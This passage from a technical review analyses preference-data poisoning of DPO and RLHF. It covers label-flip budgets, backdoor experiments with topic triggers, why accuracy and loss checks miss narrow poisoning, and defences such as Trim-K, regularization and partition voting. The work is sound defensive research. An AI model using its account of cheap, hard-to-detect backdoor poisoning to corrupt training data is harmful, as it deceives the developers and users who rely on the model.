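Yang and colleagues reduce the attack to this equation, after adding a small quadratic penalty to the loss so that training has a single end point. The attacker can only choose which existing vectors to include in the sum. Deciding whether any selection satisfies the equation exactly is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. But the attacker does not need an exact solution. If the sum is a distance $\varepsilon$ from $-g^\dagger$, and the loss has curvature of at least $m$ in every direction, the trained parameters end up within $\varepsilon/m$ of the target.

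The medical example shows how the budget follows from the aim. Let $\beta = 1$ and $b = 0$, and leave out the penalty. The 9,900 other pairs have $v = (1,0)$ and the 100 medical pairs have $v = (0,1)$, and in both groups 90% of honest labels favour the better answer. The clean model then gives the better answer a probability of 0.9 everywhere. An attacker who wants to lower this to 0.4 on the medical question, and to change nothing else, faces the gradient

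$$g^\dagger = \big(0,\; 100\times(0.4-0.9)\big) = (0,\,-50).$$

Each flip of a correct medical label adds $(0,1)$, so the attack takes 50 flips, or 0.5% of the data. To get the same result on the other subjects, the attacker needs another $9{,}900\times 0.5 = 4{,}950$ flips, which brings the total to half the dataset.

Finding the right pairs can be fast. In a small test on 50 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), Yang and colleagues planted an attack of seven flips and gave two search methods only the target gradient. Both found all seven, and the faster one took about 0.14 milliseconds. The policy trained on the recovered flips ended up about 19 times as far from the clean policy as from the attacker's target. However, the researchers had computed the target from flips they had already chosen, so a seven-flip solution was certain to exist. The test shows that an attacker can find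 a small attack when one exists, but not how many flips an arbitrary target would need.

### When no set of K flips is enough

A lower bound on the number of flips follows from the size of each shift. If feature vectors have length at most 1, a flip moves the gradient by at most $2\beta$, so $K$ flips move it by at most $2\beta K$. An attacker who needs to get within $\varepsilon$ of cancelling $g^\dagger$ therefore needs at least

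$$K \ge \frac{\|g^\dagger\|-\varepsilon}{2\beta}$$

flips. In the medical example the bound is 25 flips for the narrow attack and 2,476 for the broad one. The true numbers are twice as large because the vectors there have length 1, half the maximum.

Yang and colleagues point out that a smaller $\beta$ weakens every flip, so cancelling a given $g^\dagger$ takes more flips. A smaller $\beta$ protects less than this suggests, because the gradient of each clean pair also contains a factor of $\beta$, and the two factors cancel in the part of $g^\dagger$ that comes from the data. The budget then depends on $\beta$ only through the margins at the target and the quadratic penalty, which does not shrink with $\beta$.

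The bound is also optimistic for the attacker, since it assumes that all the shifts point the same way. Yang and colleagues give a second condition that takes directions into account. Put the vectors $\beta v_i$ side by side as the columns of a matrix $V$, and let $\|V\|_2$ be its spectral norm, the largest factor by which $V$ can stretch any vector. A choice of $K$ flips corresponds to a vector with $K$ ones and zeros elsewhere, which has length $\sqrt K$. The resulting shift cannot be longer than $\sqrt K\,\|V\|_2$, so no attack with $K$ flips succeeds if

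$$\|g^\dagger\| - \varepsilon > \sqrt{K}\,\|V\|_2.$$

A third condition uses the length $B$ of the longest column and the coherence $\mu$, which is the largest absolute cosine between any two columns. It rules out $K$ flips if

$$(\|g^\dagger\|-\varepsilon)^2 > B^2\big[K + \mu K(K-1)\big].$$

Suppose there are 100 pairs whose shifts all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and the attacker must exactly cancel a target gradient of length 5. The sum of $K$ perpendicular shifts has length only $\sqrt K$, so the attacker needs at least 25 pairs, whereas five could be enough if the shifts were aligned. The spectral norm is 1, so the spectral condition rules out every budget up to 24. The third condition would still rule out budgets up to 11 if the coherence were 0.1 instead of zero, but only up to 4 if it were 1.

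Both conditions are hard to satisfy on a large real dataset. Coherence is a maximum over all pairs of columns, so any two comparisons with parallel feature differences raise it to 1. The spectral norm condition is weak for rare topics because unrelated pairs can make the norm large. In the medical example, thousands of aligned non-medical pairs raise it to $\sqrt{9900}\approx 99.5$. This is larger than the medical target gradient of 50, so the condition cannot rule out even a single flip, although 49 flips would fall short of the target. For the broad attack, the same condition rules out every budget up to 2,475.

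A defender can compute the spectral norm and the coherence from altered data, since a flip only reverses the sign of a column, but computing $g^\dagger$ requires the clean labels, which the defender lacks. Each calculation also covers only one target, while an attacker may accept any of many harmful policies. Even if neither condition holds for some budget, an attack of that size may not exist.

### The damage from 5% to 30%

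In their later work on defence, Yang and colleagues measured how far standard DPO moves as the budget grows. They took 6,000 training pairs from each of three datasets and trained a log-linear policy on features from a small frozen text encoder. The attacker's target was the mirror image of the clean policy, with every learned preference reversed by the same amount. The table shows the KL divergence from the clean policy to the attacked one over the two responses of each held-out pair, averaged over three runs.

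| Dataset | 5% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.076 | 0.110 |
| Anthropic's dialogue data | 0.015 | 0.034 | 0.083 | 0.120 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.049 | 0.071 |

These numbers are easier to read as probabilities. If the clean model prefers one of two responses with a probability of 70%, a KL of 0.015 corresponds to a drop to about 62%. The other SHP values correspond to 57%, 51% and 47%. An attacker with 5% of the labels would weaken such a preference, and one with 20% would reduce it almost to 50%. The conversion is only a rough guide because the KL is an average, which can combine large changes on some pairs with small ones on others.

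The first flips seem to do the most damage. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the shift, so if each flip added the same shift, flipping six times as many labels would multiply KL by roughly 36. Going from 5% to 30% of the labels multiplied it by only 7 to 8, as expected from a search that picks the most useful pairs first.

With 5% of the labels flipped, about two thirds of the target gradient remained uncancelled on every dataset, so the attacker was far from a full reversal. At 30%, only between 10% and 17% remained. The number of flips needed to reverse what the model has learned depends on how consistent the honest labels are. On an isolated topic where a share $p$ of them favours one answer, moving the model's probability from $p$ to $1-p$ requires flipping a share $2p-1$ of the pairs. That is 30% when $p = 0.65$ and 80% when $p = 0.9$. Flipping 30% probably came close to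 a full reversal because the frozen features predict the labels poorly in these datasets. With better features and more consistent annotators, the same attack should require more flips.

Yang and colleagues call the 30% setting a severe stress test, not an estimate of how much data a real attacker would control. Someone with write access to a dataset could flip 30% of its labels as easily as 1%, but the larger change would be much easier to notice.

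### Larger datasets

An attacker with a broad aim needs more flips when the dataset is larger. The target gradient is a sum over all pairs, so doubling the dataset with similar pairs roughly doubles both $g^\dagger$ and the lower bound on flips. The share of the data the attacker has to control stays about the same.

Nika and colleagues studied the corresponding question for attackers who add pairs. They prove that a number of added pairs roughly proportional to the size of the existing dataset is enough to bring DPO close to a target policy. Yang and colleagues cite this result as showing that the attacker needs that many, but this is stronger than what the paper proves. Its lower bound on the number of added pairs is

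$$2\left\lceil \frac{\lambda}{2\xi}\big(\|\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\text{ref}}\|-\sqrt{\varepsilon'}\big)^2\right\rceil - \bar n,$$

where $\bar n$ is the number of existing pairs, $\lambda$ is the strength of the quadratic penalty, $\varepsilon'$ is the allowed squared distance from the target and $\xi\approx 0.278$ is a constant. The first term is the number needed when there are no existing data. Subtracting $\bar n$ allows for the possibility that every existing pair already helps the attacker. The bound therefore falls as the dataset grows, and Nika and colleagues acknowledge that it can become vacuous.

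The gap closes if the added pairs obey the same limit on feature length as the others. Each added pair then has a gradient of length $\beta\,\sigma(-z)\,\|v\|$, which is less than $2\beta$, so the attacker needs more than $\|g^\dagger\|/(2\beta)$ added pairs to cancel the clean gradient exactly. This number does grow with the dataset. The argument does not apply to the setting of Nika and colleagues, because they allow the attacker to create any feature difference, however large.

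### Narrow behaviours

The published attacks that poison the smallest share of pairs have a narrow aim. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (2024), Junlin Wu and others flipped existing labels to make a reward model rate a chosen outcome higher or lower. In the best case for the attacker, which is not typical, flipping 0.3% of the labels gave a success rate of 100%. That figure covers only the reward model, and the language model still has to learn the behaviour from that reward.

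*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan and others, 2024) reported that poisoning 0.5% of the preference data could be enough to implant a backdoor with DPO, compared with about 4% in earlier work on proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. A plausible reason is that DPO trains the language model directly on the poisoned responses. With PPO, the reward model first has to learn to favour the behaviour, and the language model then has to produce it during training to be rewarded for it. But the two percentages come from different studies, so the eightfold difference is not a controlled comparison of the algorithms.

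Nika and colleagues conclude from theory that DPO becomes harder to manipulate, relative to RLHF, as the attacker's target moves further from the reference model. This does not really conflict with the backdoor findings, because their result concerns moving a whole log-linear policy to a target, and a backdoor leaves nearly all of the policy unchanged.

*PoisonBench* (Tingchen Fu and others, 2024) varied the share of poisoned pairs and found a log-linear relationship between that share and the effect of the attack. If the effect grows smoothly like this, there is no threshold below which a dataset is safe, but the relationship may not hold for shares much smaller than those tested.

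A more recent experiment reached much lower success rates with far more poisoned data. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapted the PoisonBench training procedure and poisoned 10% of the preference pairs. The trigger was the topic of artificial intelligence, and the target behaviour was to express an unrequested negative opinion of it. In each poisoned pair, the preferred response contained such an opinion and the rejected one gave similar information without it. These pairs were specially written, so the attacker had more freedom than one who can only flip labels.

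After DPO, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model showed the behaviour on 30% of new prompts about the topic and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 7%, up from 1% for both. Both models nonetheless learned to give the attacker's response the higher probability in almost all the poisoned training pairs. The share of pairs where they did so rose from 6.5% to 98.7% for Pythia and from 1.3% to 99.6% for Qwen.

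The gap between these figures may come from the DPO loss, which depends only on the relative probability of two responses. Suppose a model gives the attacker's response a probability of 0.01% and its rival 0.1%, with the rest going to other answers. If training changes these to 0.1% and 0.001%, the attacker's response goes from ten times less likely than its rival to a hundred times more likely, but the model still writes it only once in a thousand tries. The success rate of an attack on a reward model, such as the one behind the 0.3% figure, is closer to a measure of how the model compares two responses than of what a chatbot would write.

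Wu and colleagues ran each configuration once, so the difference between the two models may be partly chance. The contrast with the 0.5% result could be due to differences in the studies' models, triggers, target behaviours or measures of success. A poisoning budget is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as success.

### A fixed share or a fixed number

Poisoning a narrow behaviour does not necessarily require more poisoned pairs when the dataset is larger. If the trigger never occurs in clean data, the model learns how to respond to it only from the poisoned pairs. Adding clean pairs without the trigger leaves the share of flipped labels among pairs with the trigger at 100%.

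The earlier two-parameter model shows when the number of poisoned pairs an attacker needs stays fixed as the dataset grows. Suppose the clean data keep the shared parameter at $\theta_1 = 4$, which favours normal behaviour. The attacker adds $m$ pairs containing a trigger with its own parameter $\theta_2$, and training includes a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\theta_2^2$. For the model to score normal and attacker-chosen behaviour equally when the trigger is present, $\theta_2$ must reach $-4$, where each poisoned pair has weight one half.

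If the loss is a sum over pairs, the poisoned pairs and the penalty balance when $m/2 = 4\lambda$, so the attacker needs $8\lambda$ pairs however large the dataset is. If the loss is an average over $N$ pairs, they balance when $m/(2N) = 4\lambda$, so the attacker needs $8\lambda N$ pairs, a fixed share of the dataset. With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.001, that is 80 pairs among 10,000 but 8,000 among a million. Language models are often trained for only one or a few passes over the data, so each poisoned pair gets the same few updates however many clean pairs surround it. This is closer to the summed loss, though later clean updates could weaken the behaviour.

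Experiments outside preference tuning support the idea that a fixed number of poisoned examples can be enough. Souly and others (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data containing poisoned documents. About 250 documents implanted a backdoor at every size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They found a similar pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data. The attackers in these experiments wrote their own examples, so the result does not show that a fixed number of flipped labels would be enough. To flip the majority of pairs on an ordinary topic, an attacker needs more flips as the number of pairs on that topic grows. A fixed number would be enough only if the topic stayed rare as the data grew.

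The variety of the poisoned examples may matter as well as their number. BenchDoor's main experiments used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. In one, the attack was meant to make a 3-billion-parameter model label any text about artificial intelligence as negative. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000, the attack succeeded on at least 99% of new texts. When Wu and colleagues instead made 200 poisoned examples by repeating or paraphrasing about 50 originals, it succeeded on fewer than 8%.

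They think the narrower coverage may be part of the reason. In a second task, with multiple-choice questions, the success rate was 56% with 200 training examples made by repeating 50 originals four times, and more than 92% with 200 made by paraphrasing. An attacker who flips labels cannot vary the wording and has to rely on the variety already in the dataset.

### Why an average score misses a narrow change

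The usual check on a preference-tuned model is its accuracy on held-out pairs, the share in which it favours the response that annotators preferred. Suppose a test has 1,000 pairs, 10 of them on the attacked topic, and a clean model gets 70% of all pairs right, including nine of the ten. If the attack leaves only one of the ten right, the overall accuracy falls by 0.8 percentage points. The sampling error of a test this size is about 1.4 points, so the drop looks like chance. If an acceptable sampling error is half the drop, or 0.4 points, the test would need about 13,000 pairs.

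Scoring a clean model on the same test would make the change easier to see, because the two models would answer eight specific pairs differently. But a defender who had a clean model would not need the attacked one. If the behaviour depends on a trigger that does not occur in the test, the accuracy might not change at all, however large the test is.

Held-out accuracy is even more misleading when the test pairs come from the altered dataset. Suppose annotators had preferred the correct medical answer in 90 of 100 pairs, and the attacker flipped those 90 labels. Every label on the topic would then favour the wrong answer. A model that learned this answer would score 100% on held-out pairs from the topic. A model trained and tested on clean labels would score only 90%, so the attack would appear to have improved the model.

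An average KL can be just as misleading, because weakening many preferences slightly can give the same value as reversing a few. If an attack changes the model's probability of giving the better answer from 90% to 10%, the KL on that prompt is about 1.76. If this happens on only 0.85% of prompts and the rest are unchanged, the average is 0.015, the same average that a 5% attack produced on SHP.

An average score can rise even when some training pairs are poisoned, as the BenchDoor experiment with DPO shows. A separate test compared each model's answers with the responses that annotators had preferred in Anthropic's dialogue data. After training with 10% poisoned pairs, Qwen's score on this test rose from 58.2% to 76.5%, and Pythia's from 39.4% to 40.4%. The other 90% of the pairs still taught the models to be helpful, and the test was not designed to detect unrequested opinions about artificial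 intelligence.

Checking the loss on individual training examples does not necessarily help either. In the supervised experiments, Wu and colleagues tried to find the poisoned examples by their loss after two passes over the data. They computed the probability that a random poisoned example has a higher loss than a random clean one, which would be 50% if loss were uninformative. It was 2.9%, 0.0% and 0.0% on the three tasks, so the poisoned examples almost always had the lower loss. They suggest that removing the examples with the lowest loss might work, but a defender would first have to know that the model had learned the poisoned examples best.

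## Methods built for chosen flips

An attacker who can flip every label can reverse every preference in the data, so a guarantee against chosen flips has to assume a budget, which limits how many labels the attacker can flip. The guarantee must hold for every set of flips within that budget, including the set that an attacker who knows the defence would choose. It also needs a reference target, which is the model that the defended model should stay close to.

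Yang and colleagues use the clean policy as the target in their work on defence. A model can come close to that target and still give bad answers if the honest labels were bad. Other theories compare the trained model with the best policy under the true reward. This comparison is closer to what a user cares about, but it requires assumptions about how annotators choose.

With either target, a method can resist every flip by ignoring the labels and returning the reference model, but it then learns nothing. A useful bound therefore has to count both the harm the defence does when the labels are clean and the harm that flips still cause despite it.

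### Trim-K

Yang and colleagues call their main method Trim-K. It relies on the fact that flipping a pair in a log-linear model shifts its gradient by $\beta v$. The defender gives each pair the score

$$s_i = \beta\,\|v_i\|,$$

removes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores, and trains with ordinary DPO on the other $N-K$. A flip leaves the score unchanged, so the score carries no information about whether anyone has flipped the pair, and the defender keeps the same pairs whatever the attacker does.

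Let $F$ be the average DPO loss on the full clean dataset, and let $\tilde F_G$ be the average loss on the kept pairs $G$ with whatever labels they now have. Write $\delta(K)$ for the highest score among the kept pairs. For every set of at most $K$ flips,

$$\|\nabla\tilde F_G(\theta) - \nabla F(\theta)\| \;\le\; B_G + \frac{K\,\delta(K)}{N-K}.$$

The second term is the surviving attack. In the worst case all $K$ flips fall on kept pairs, each shifts the total gradient by at most $\delta(K)$, and the average is over $N-K$ pairs. The first term, $B_G$, is the clean-data bias, the largest gap between the gradients of the trimmed and the full dataset when every label is honest. The defender pays this cost even if nobody attacks. Yang and colleagues bound it using the scores alone:

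$$B_G \le \frac{K\,\delta(K) + \sum_{j=1}^K s_{(j)}}{N},$$

where $s_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th highest score.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 pairs have a score of 2, the rest have a score of 0.1, and $K = 100$. Without a defence, an attacker can shift the average gradient by up to $100\times 2/10{,}000 = 0.02$. After trimming, the attacker can shift it by at most 0.001. But the bound on the clean-data bias is 0.021, so the total bound is 0.022, which is higher than the 0.02 without a defence.

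This happens with any set of scores. The worst shift under plain DPO is at most $\sum_{j\le K}s_{(j)}/N$, and the bound on $B_G$ includes that same sum, so the formula cannot show that trimming helps. The true bias is often smaller, because the formula assumes that all removed pairs have full weight and gradients that point the same way. At the start of training, when every weight is one half, the bias in the example is at most 0.0105, and trimming does better than plain DPO. Yang and colleagues say that their bounds do not rank the methods.

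A bound on gradients gives a bound on policies only if the loss has some minimum curvature. If the gradient bound is $\Delta$ and the curvature is at least $\mu$ in the region where training takes place, the attacked and clean parameters differ by at most $\Delta/\mu$, however long training runs. The KL divergence between the two policies is then at most $\tfrac12(\Delta/\mu)^2$. Without a minimum curvature, the gap could grow with every step.

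The curvature is small for a rare topic. In the example of 10,000 pairs with 100 on one medical question, suppose every $v$ has length 1, $\beta = 1$ and $K = 51$. The formula for the bias then gives a $\Delta$ of about 0.015. The curvature in the medical direction is at most 0.0025, so the bound allows the margin on the medical question to move by about 6, far more than an attacker needs to reverse the answer. Every pair also has the same score, so the ranking does not place medical pairs ahead of any others for removal. The score measures the length of the shift but does not account for how few other pairs constrain the same direction.

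### Soft trimming and regularization

Hard trimming discards a pair completely even if its score is only just above the cutoff. Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but gives the one at rank $r \le K$ the weight

$$w = e^{-(K+1-r)/\tau},$$

while pairs below the cutoff keep a weight of 1. A small $\tau$ brings the method close to hard trimming and a large one brings it close to DPO. In their largest experiment, Yang and colleagues used $K = 48{,}000$ and $\tau = 20{,}000$. The top-ranked pair then has a weight of 0.09, the pair halfway to the cutoff has 0.30, and the average over the top $K$ is about 0.38.

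Either method can also include a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\|^2$ for moving away from the reference parameters. The penalty adds $\lambda$ to the curvature, but it also pulls the model away from the clean policy. If training stays within a distance $R$ of the reference, the bound on the parameters becomes

$$\frac{\Delta + \lambda R}{\mu + \lambda}.$$

This is a weighted average of the old bound $\Delta/\mu$ and $R$, so the penalty lowers the bound only if the old one was above $R$, and never takes it below $R$. Two models that both stay within $R$ of the reference can be at most $2R$ apart anyway, so the formal gain is modest. The experiments are better evidence for regularization.

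### Results for highest-impact and policy-targeted flips

The main test used 160,000 SHP pairs, a log-linear policy on frozen features, and 48,000 flipped labels (30%). The defender knew the correct $K$. Yang and colleagues measured candKL, the KL divergence from the clean policy to the trained one, over 100 fixed candidate responses to each of 5,000 held-out prompts. One attack flipped the pairs with the highest scores. The policy-targeted attack chose flips to push the model towards the mirror image of the clean policy.

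| Method | No attack | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Policy-targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO, regularized | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K, regularized | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K, regularized | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

Trim-K cut candKL from 0.155 to 0.018 against highest-impact flips. This is the easiest possible case for the method, since the attacker flips exactly the pairs the defender removes. The remaining 0.018 comes from training on less data, and Trim-K with the same $K$ also scored 0.018 on unattacked data.

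Against the policy-targeted attack, Trim-K did worse than no defence. The attacker chose pairs for their direction as well as their length, and Trim-K removed only 20,232 of the 48,000 flipped pairs (42%), along with 27,768 honest ones. Trimming lowered the share of flipped labels only from 30% to about 25%, and the honest pairs it removed were among those with the most influence. This probably explains why the attack became stronger.

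Regularization accounts for most of the reduction in candKL in the last column. On its own it lowered candKL from 0.289 to 0.130, and adding trimming lowered it to 0.118. WDPO and KLDPO, two methods designed for shifts in the data distribution, did slightly better at 0.103 and 0.107. But regularization also leaves the model 0.069 from the clean policy when there is no attack, so part of its success comes from learning less from all labels, whether clean or flipped.

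The small gain from trimming seems to depend on the scores. When Yang and colleagues kept the penalty but removed the same number of pairs at random, candKL under the policy-targeted attack was 0.009 higher on average over ten trials. Under random flips and on clean data, random removal was slightly better than trimming by score. High-scoring pairs are the most useful when their labels have not been flipped, so removing them is only worthwhile if the attacker also favours them.

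A small neural network gave similar results. With 6,000 pairs and 30% targeted flips, candKL was 0.213 for DPO, 0.297 for Trim-K, 0.141 for regularized DPO and 0.115 for regularized Trim-K. The size of each shift changes as a network trains, and recomputing the scores every 500 steps improved regularized Trim-K's candKL to 0.106. The guarantee does not cover the network, because its proof needs fixed shifts and a convex loss.

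### When the budget is wrong

The bound holds only if $K$ is at least the true number of flips, so a cautious defender will choose a high value. On clean data, setting $K$ to 48,000 worsened candKL by 0.018 with hard trimming and by 0.007 with soft trimming.

The trade-off is harder to justify for smaller attacks. In the earlier experiments on three datasets, which do not use candKL, a 5% attack on SHP left DPO at a KL of 0.015 from the clean policy, compared with 0.018 for Trim-K and 0.030 for regularized Trim-K. Regularized Trim-K did more harm than the attack on all three datasets at 5% but helped on all three at 30%, where its KL on SHP was 0.039, compared with 0.110 for DPO.

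Yang and colleagues also held the targeted attack at 20% and varied the defender's $K$ from 0 to 32% of the data. Without regularization, Trim-K generally did worse as $K$ increased. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the KL rose from 0.082 with no trimming to 0.110 at 32%. With regularization, the choice of $K$ made little difference.

The defender then picked $K$ by measuring the distance to the clean policy on 500 held-out pairs. For unregularized Trim-K, this procedure chose $K = 0$ in eight of nine runs, so the method usually did best with no trimming. For the regularized version, it mostly chose 32%, well above the 20% of labels that were actually flipped. A value of $K$ that works well is therefore not an estimate of how many labels were flipped. Defenders also can't use this procedure in practice, because it requires the clean policy, and having that would make the defense unnecessary.

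### Theory of adversarially corrupted preferences

Other researchers study how fast the unavoidable error grows with the share of corrupted pairs, $\alpha = K/N$. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) consider an attacker who inspects the finished dataset and can change both features and labels in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the pairs. They call this Huber contamination, although Huber's adversary has to act before the sample is drawn. Their setting is a multi-step decision problem in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features.

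Their method fits the reward model by trimmed maximum likelihood. It looks for the parameters and the subset of $(1-\alpha)N$ pairs that together give the highest likelihood, by fitting a model, keeping the pairs to which the model assigns the highest probability, and refitting. It then chooses a policy pessimistically, scoring each one by its reward under the least favourable model that still fits the data reasonably well.

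This procedure, unlike Trim-K, uses the labels to decide what to remove, so it can remove the intact pairs on a topic where most labels are wrong, as the loss-based filters can. The theorem excludes this situation by requiring the data to vary in every direction by at least $5\alpha$, which in the medical example limits the attacker to 20 flips.

Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, let the attacker change only labels and study single-step problems, which are closer to preference tuning. The table compares how the error that remains with unlimited data grows with $\alpha$.

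| Assumption about the data | Labels and features altered (Mandal) | Labels altered (Zhou) |
|---|---|---|
| They vary in every feature direction (uniform coverage) | nearly $\alpha$ | $\alpha$ |
| They vary enough in the directions that matter for a comparison policy (relative condition number) | $\alpha^{1/4}$ | $\sqrt\alpha$ |
| They satisfy a related condition on the target policy's average features (generalized coverage ratio) | $\sqrt\alpha$ | – |

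At $\alpha = 0.51\%$, the rates $\alpha$, $\sqrt\alpha$ and $\alpha^{1/4}$ are 0.005, 0.07 and 0.27. These rates are multiplied by constants that can be large, such as $1/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the slope of the sigmoid at the largest margin the model can reach. $1/\gamma$ is about 10 if margins go up to 2 and about 57 if they go up to 4. Zhou and colleagues report that the uniform-coverage result of Mandal and colleagues omits this factor because of an error in the proof.

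Zhou and colleagues obtain their rates without removing any pairs. Their loss is the one used in rDPO, restricted to parameters of limited size. If we write $c = 1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ for the correction factor in rDPO and leave out logarithmic terms, their bound on the parameter error is proportional to

$$\frac{c}{\gamma}\left(\sqrt{\alpha} + \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}\right),$$

in nearly the same covariance-weighted norm that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues used. The second term is the cost of random flips, and it vanishes as the number of pairs $n$ grows. The first term is the cost of chosen flips, and it stays the same however much data there is. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the factor $c$ is 1 and the loss is that of ordinary DPO. Plain DPO with a cap on its parameters therefore has a worst-case guarantee too, and correcting for random flips makes that guarantee weaker.

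The factor $c$ matters most when the random flips are deliberate. To protect annotators' privacy, a project can flip each label at random before storing it. A common choice is to flip 27% of them, which makes $c$ about 2.2. If an attacker alters the labels before this step, the random flips weaken the attack and the correction restores it to its original strength, so the first term is $\sqrt\alpha/\gamma$. If the attacker alters the stored labels afterwards, the correction amplifies the attack and the first term is $c$ times as large.

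When $\alpha$ is small, these rates can make a narrow attack look less harmful than it is. Under uniform coverage, the bound is proportional to $\alpha/\xi$, where $\xi$ is the variation in the least-covered direction. In the medical example, $\xi = 0.01$, so 51 flips give $\alpha/\xi = 0.51$, which matches the share of flipped labels found by counting the labels on that topic.

Coverage also affects RLHF and DPO differently. RLHF with a pessimistic choice of policy avoids answers whose reward is uncertain, so it needs good coverage only for the policy it is compared with. The bound for DPO depends on the worst coverage of any policy in the class. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work showing that standard DPO cannot avoid this dependence.

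Better methods cannot remove the error altogether. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which studies numerical rewards instead of preferences, proves that a loss of order $d\alpha$ is unavoidable for linear problems with $d$ features, even if the adversary changes only rewards. The factor $d$ makes sense if the data is split equally among $d$ topics, because an adversary who puts all the corruption on one topic corrupts a share $d\alpha$ of its data. The paper also proves that without full coverage, no method can adapt to an unknown $\alpha$, so the need to specify a budget is not unique to Trim-K.

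Ranking a fixed list of items from comparisons is a simpler version of the same problem. Agarwal and others studied it with adversarial corruption in 2020, and *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (2022) considers voters who may coordinate to corrupt the results of a popular ranking algorithm. With $n$ items, the original algorithm needs a constant number of votes on each compared pair, while the proofs for the protected versions require a number that grows with $\log n$. With the extra votes, honest voters can outnumber dishonest ones on every comparison. A preference dataset often has one label per pair, so it lacks this protection unless its developers pay for repeated labels.

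### Votes among separately trained models

Another kind of guarantee concerns one particular answer. Split the training pairs into $m$ disjoint parts, train a separate model on each, and let the models vote on which of two responses is better. Each flip falls in one part and can change at most one vote. If the vote is $a$ to $b$, the winner stays the same for every set of $r$ flips as long as

$$a - r > b + r.$$

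A vote of 20 to 5 is therefore safe against any 7 flips. Levine and Feizi developed this idea for image classifiers in 2020 and called it deep partition aggregation.

The argument makes no assumptions about features, margins or convexity, so it works for neural networks of any size. It requires that labels do not affect which part a pair goes into, that training is repeatable, and that all the models start from a copy that was not trained on the altered labels. An attacker who adds a pair also affects one part, but one who rewrites a prompt may move the pair to another part and affect both.

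A certificate for $K$ flips needs more than $2K$ parts, which quickly becomes impractical as $K$ grows. To certify against flips in 30% of 10,000 pairs, or 3,000 flips, a defender would need at least 6,001 parts, averaging fewer than two pairs each.

Voting can even reduce the number of flips an attack needs. Suppose there are 25 parts with four medical pairs each. A unanimous vote is certified against any 12 flips. But the attacker can win 13 votes by flipping three of the four medical labels in each of 13 parts. That takes 39 flips, compared with 51 against a single model trained on all the data. The attacker saves flips by winning only a narrow majority of parts and ignoring the rest.

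The simplest way to apply voting to preference data is to have several reward models vote on fixed pairs of responses. Generating text is harder, because the models would have to vote on every token, and a change in one close vote could alter all the text after it. A defender could instead use the vote to label a fresh set of pairs and train one language model on those labels. If every vote is certified, the new labels, and so the model, are the same with or without the attack. Yang and colleagues did not include voting in their comparison of defences, so their results do not show how much accuracy it would lose.

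### What the labels cannot reveal

All these methods face the same limit, whatever loss they use. Suppose two different clean datasets can both turn into the dataset that the defender sees, each with at most $K$ flips. A training method gives the same model in both cases. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the clean parameters for the two datasets and $\hat\theta$ is what the method returns, the triangle inequality gives

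$$\max\big(\|\hat\theta-\theta_1\|,\ \|\hat\theta-\theta_2\|\big) \ge \tfrac12\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|.$$

Suppose an isolated topic has 100 labels, split 60 to 40, and an attacker may have flipped up to 20 of them. The honest split could be anything from 80–20 to 40–60. DPO trained on the honest labels would settle at a margin of 1.39 for an 80–20 split and −0.41 for a 40–60 split, so every method is off by at least 0.90 in one of these cases. Standard DPO settles at 0.41 and is off by at most 0.98, so no other loss could reduce the worst-case error by even a tenth.

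A defender can tell from the labels which answer honest annotators preferred if the majority is large enough. With 100 labels and 20 possible flips, the split must be at least 71 to 29. With $K$ possible flips, even a unanimous result is not enough on a topic with $2K$ labels or fewer, which for $K = 51$ means any topic with up to 102 pairs. If most of the labels on a topic are flipped, the defender sees a majority for the wrong answer, just as if honest annotators had preferred it.

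Additional evidence can come from labels on related topics, if the same general lesson applies, or from what the language model learned before preference tuning. Both sources may be wrong on exactly the questions where people collected preferences to correct the model. Trusted labels, the identity of the annotators, and a record of where each label came from are more direct sources.

### Checks that use more than the labels

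Trusted labels work well only if they cover the attacked topic. Suppose the 10,000 pairs fall into 100 topics of equal size, honest annotators choose the better answer 90% of the time, and an attacker has flipped 51 correct labels on one topic. The defender can collect 500 new labels from trusted people.

If the defender uses them on randomly chosen pairs, about 90 of the new labels will differ from the old ones through honest error alone, with a standard deviation of almost 9. The attack adds about two differences on average, so the audit will almost certainly miss it.

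If the defender instead collects five trusted labels on each topic and compares their majority with the dataset's, the trusted majority on the attacked topic has a 99% chance of being right, and so of contradicting the 61–39 majority in the dataset. Honest errors produce about one false alarm among the other 99 topics, which a few more labels would resolve.

This check depends on grouping the data the way the attacker did. A backdoor tied to a product name might involve one or two pairs on each of many topics, and no topic's majority would change. Trusted people may also miss the same errors as the original annotators, or lack the expertise to judge a medical answer.

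Checking who gave each label helps when a few people supplied most of the flipped labels, as in the earlier example with RE-PO, but not when the attacker spreads the flips over many accounts. Privacy measures that hide annotators' identities prevent this check.

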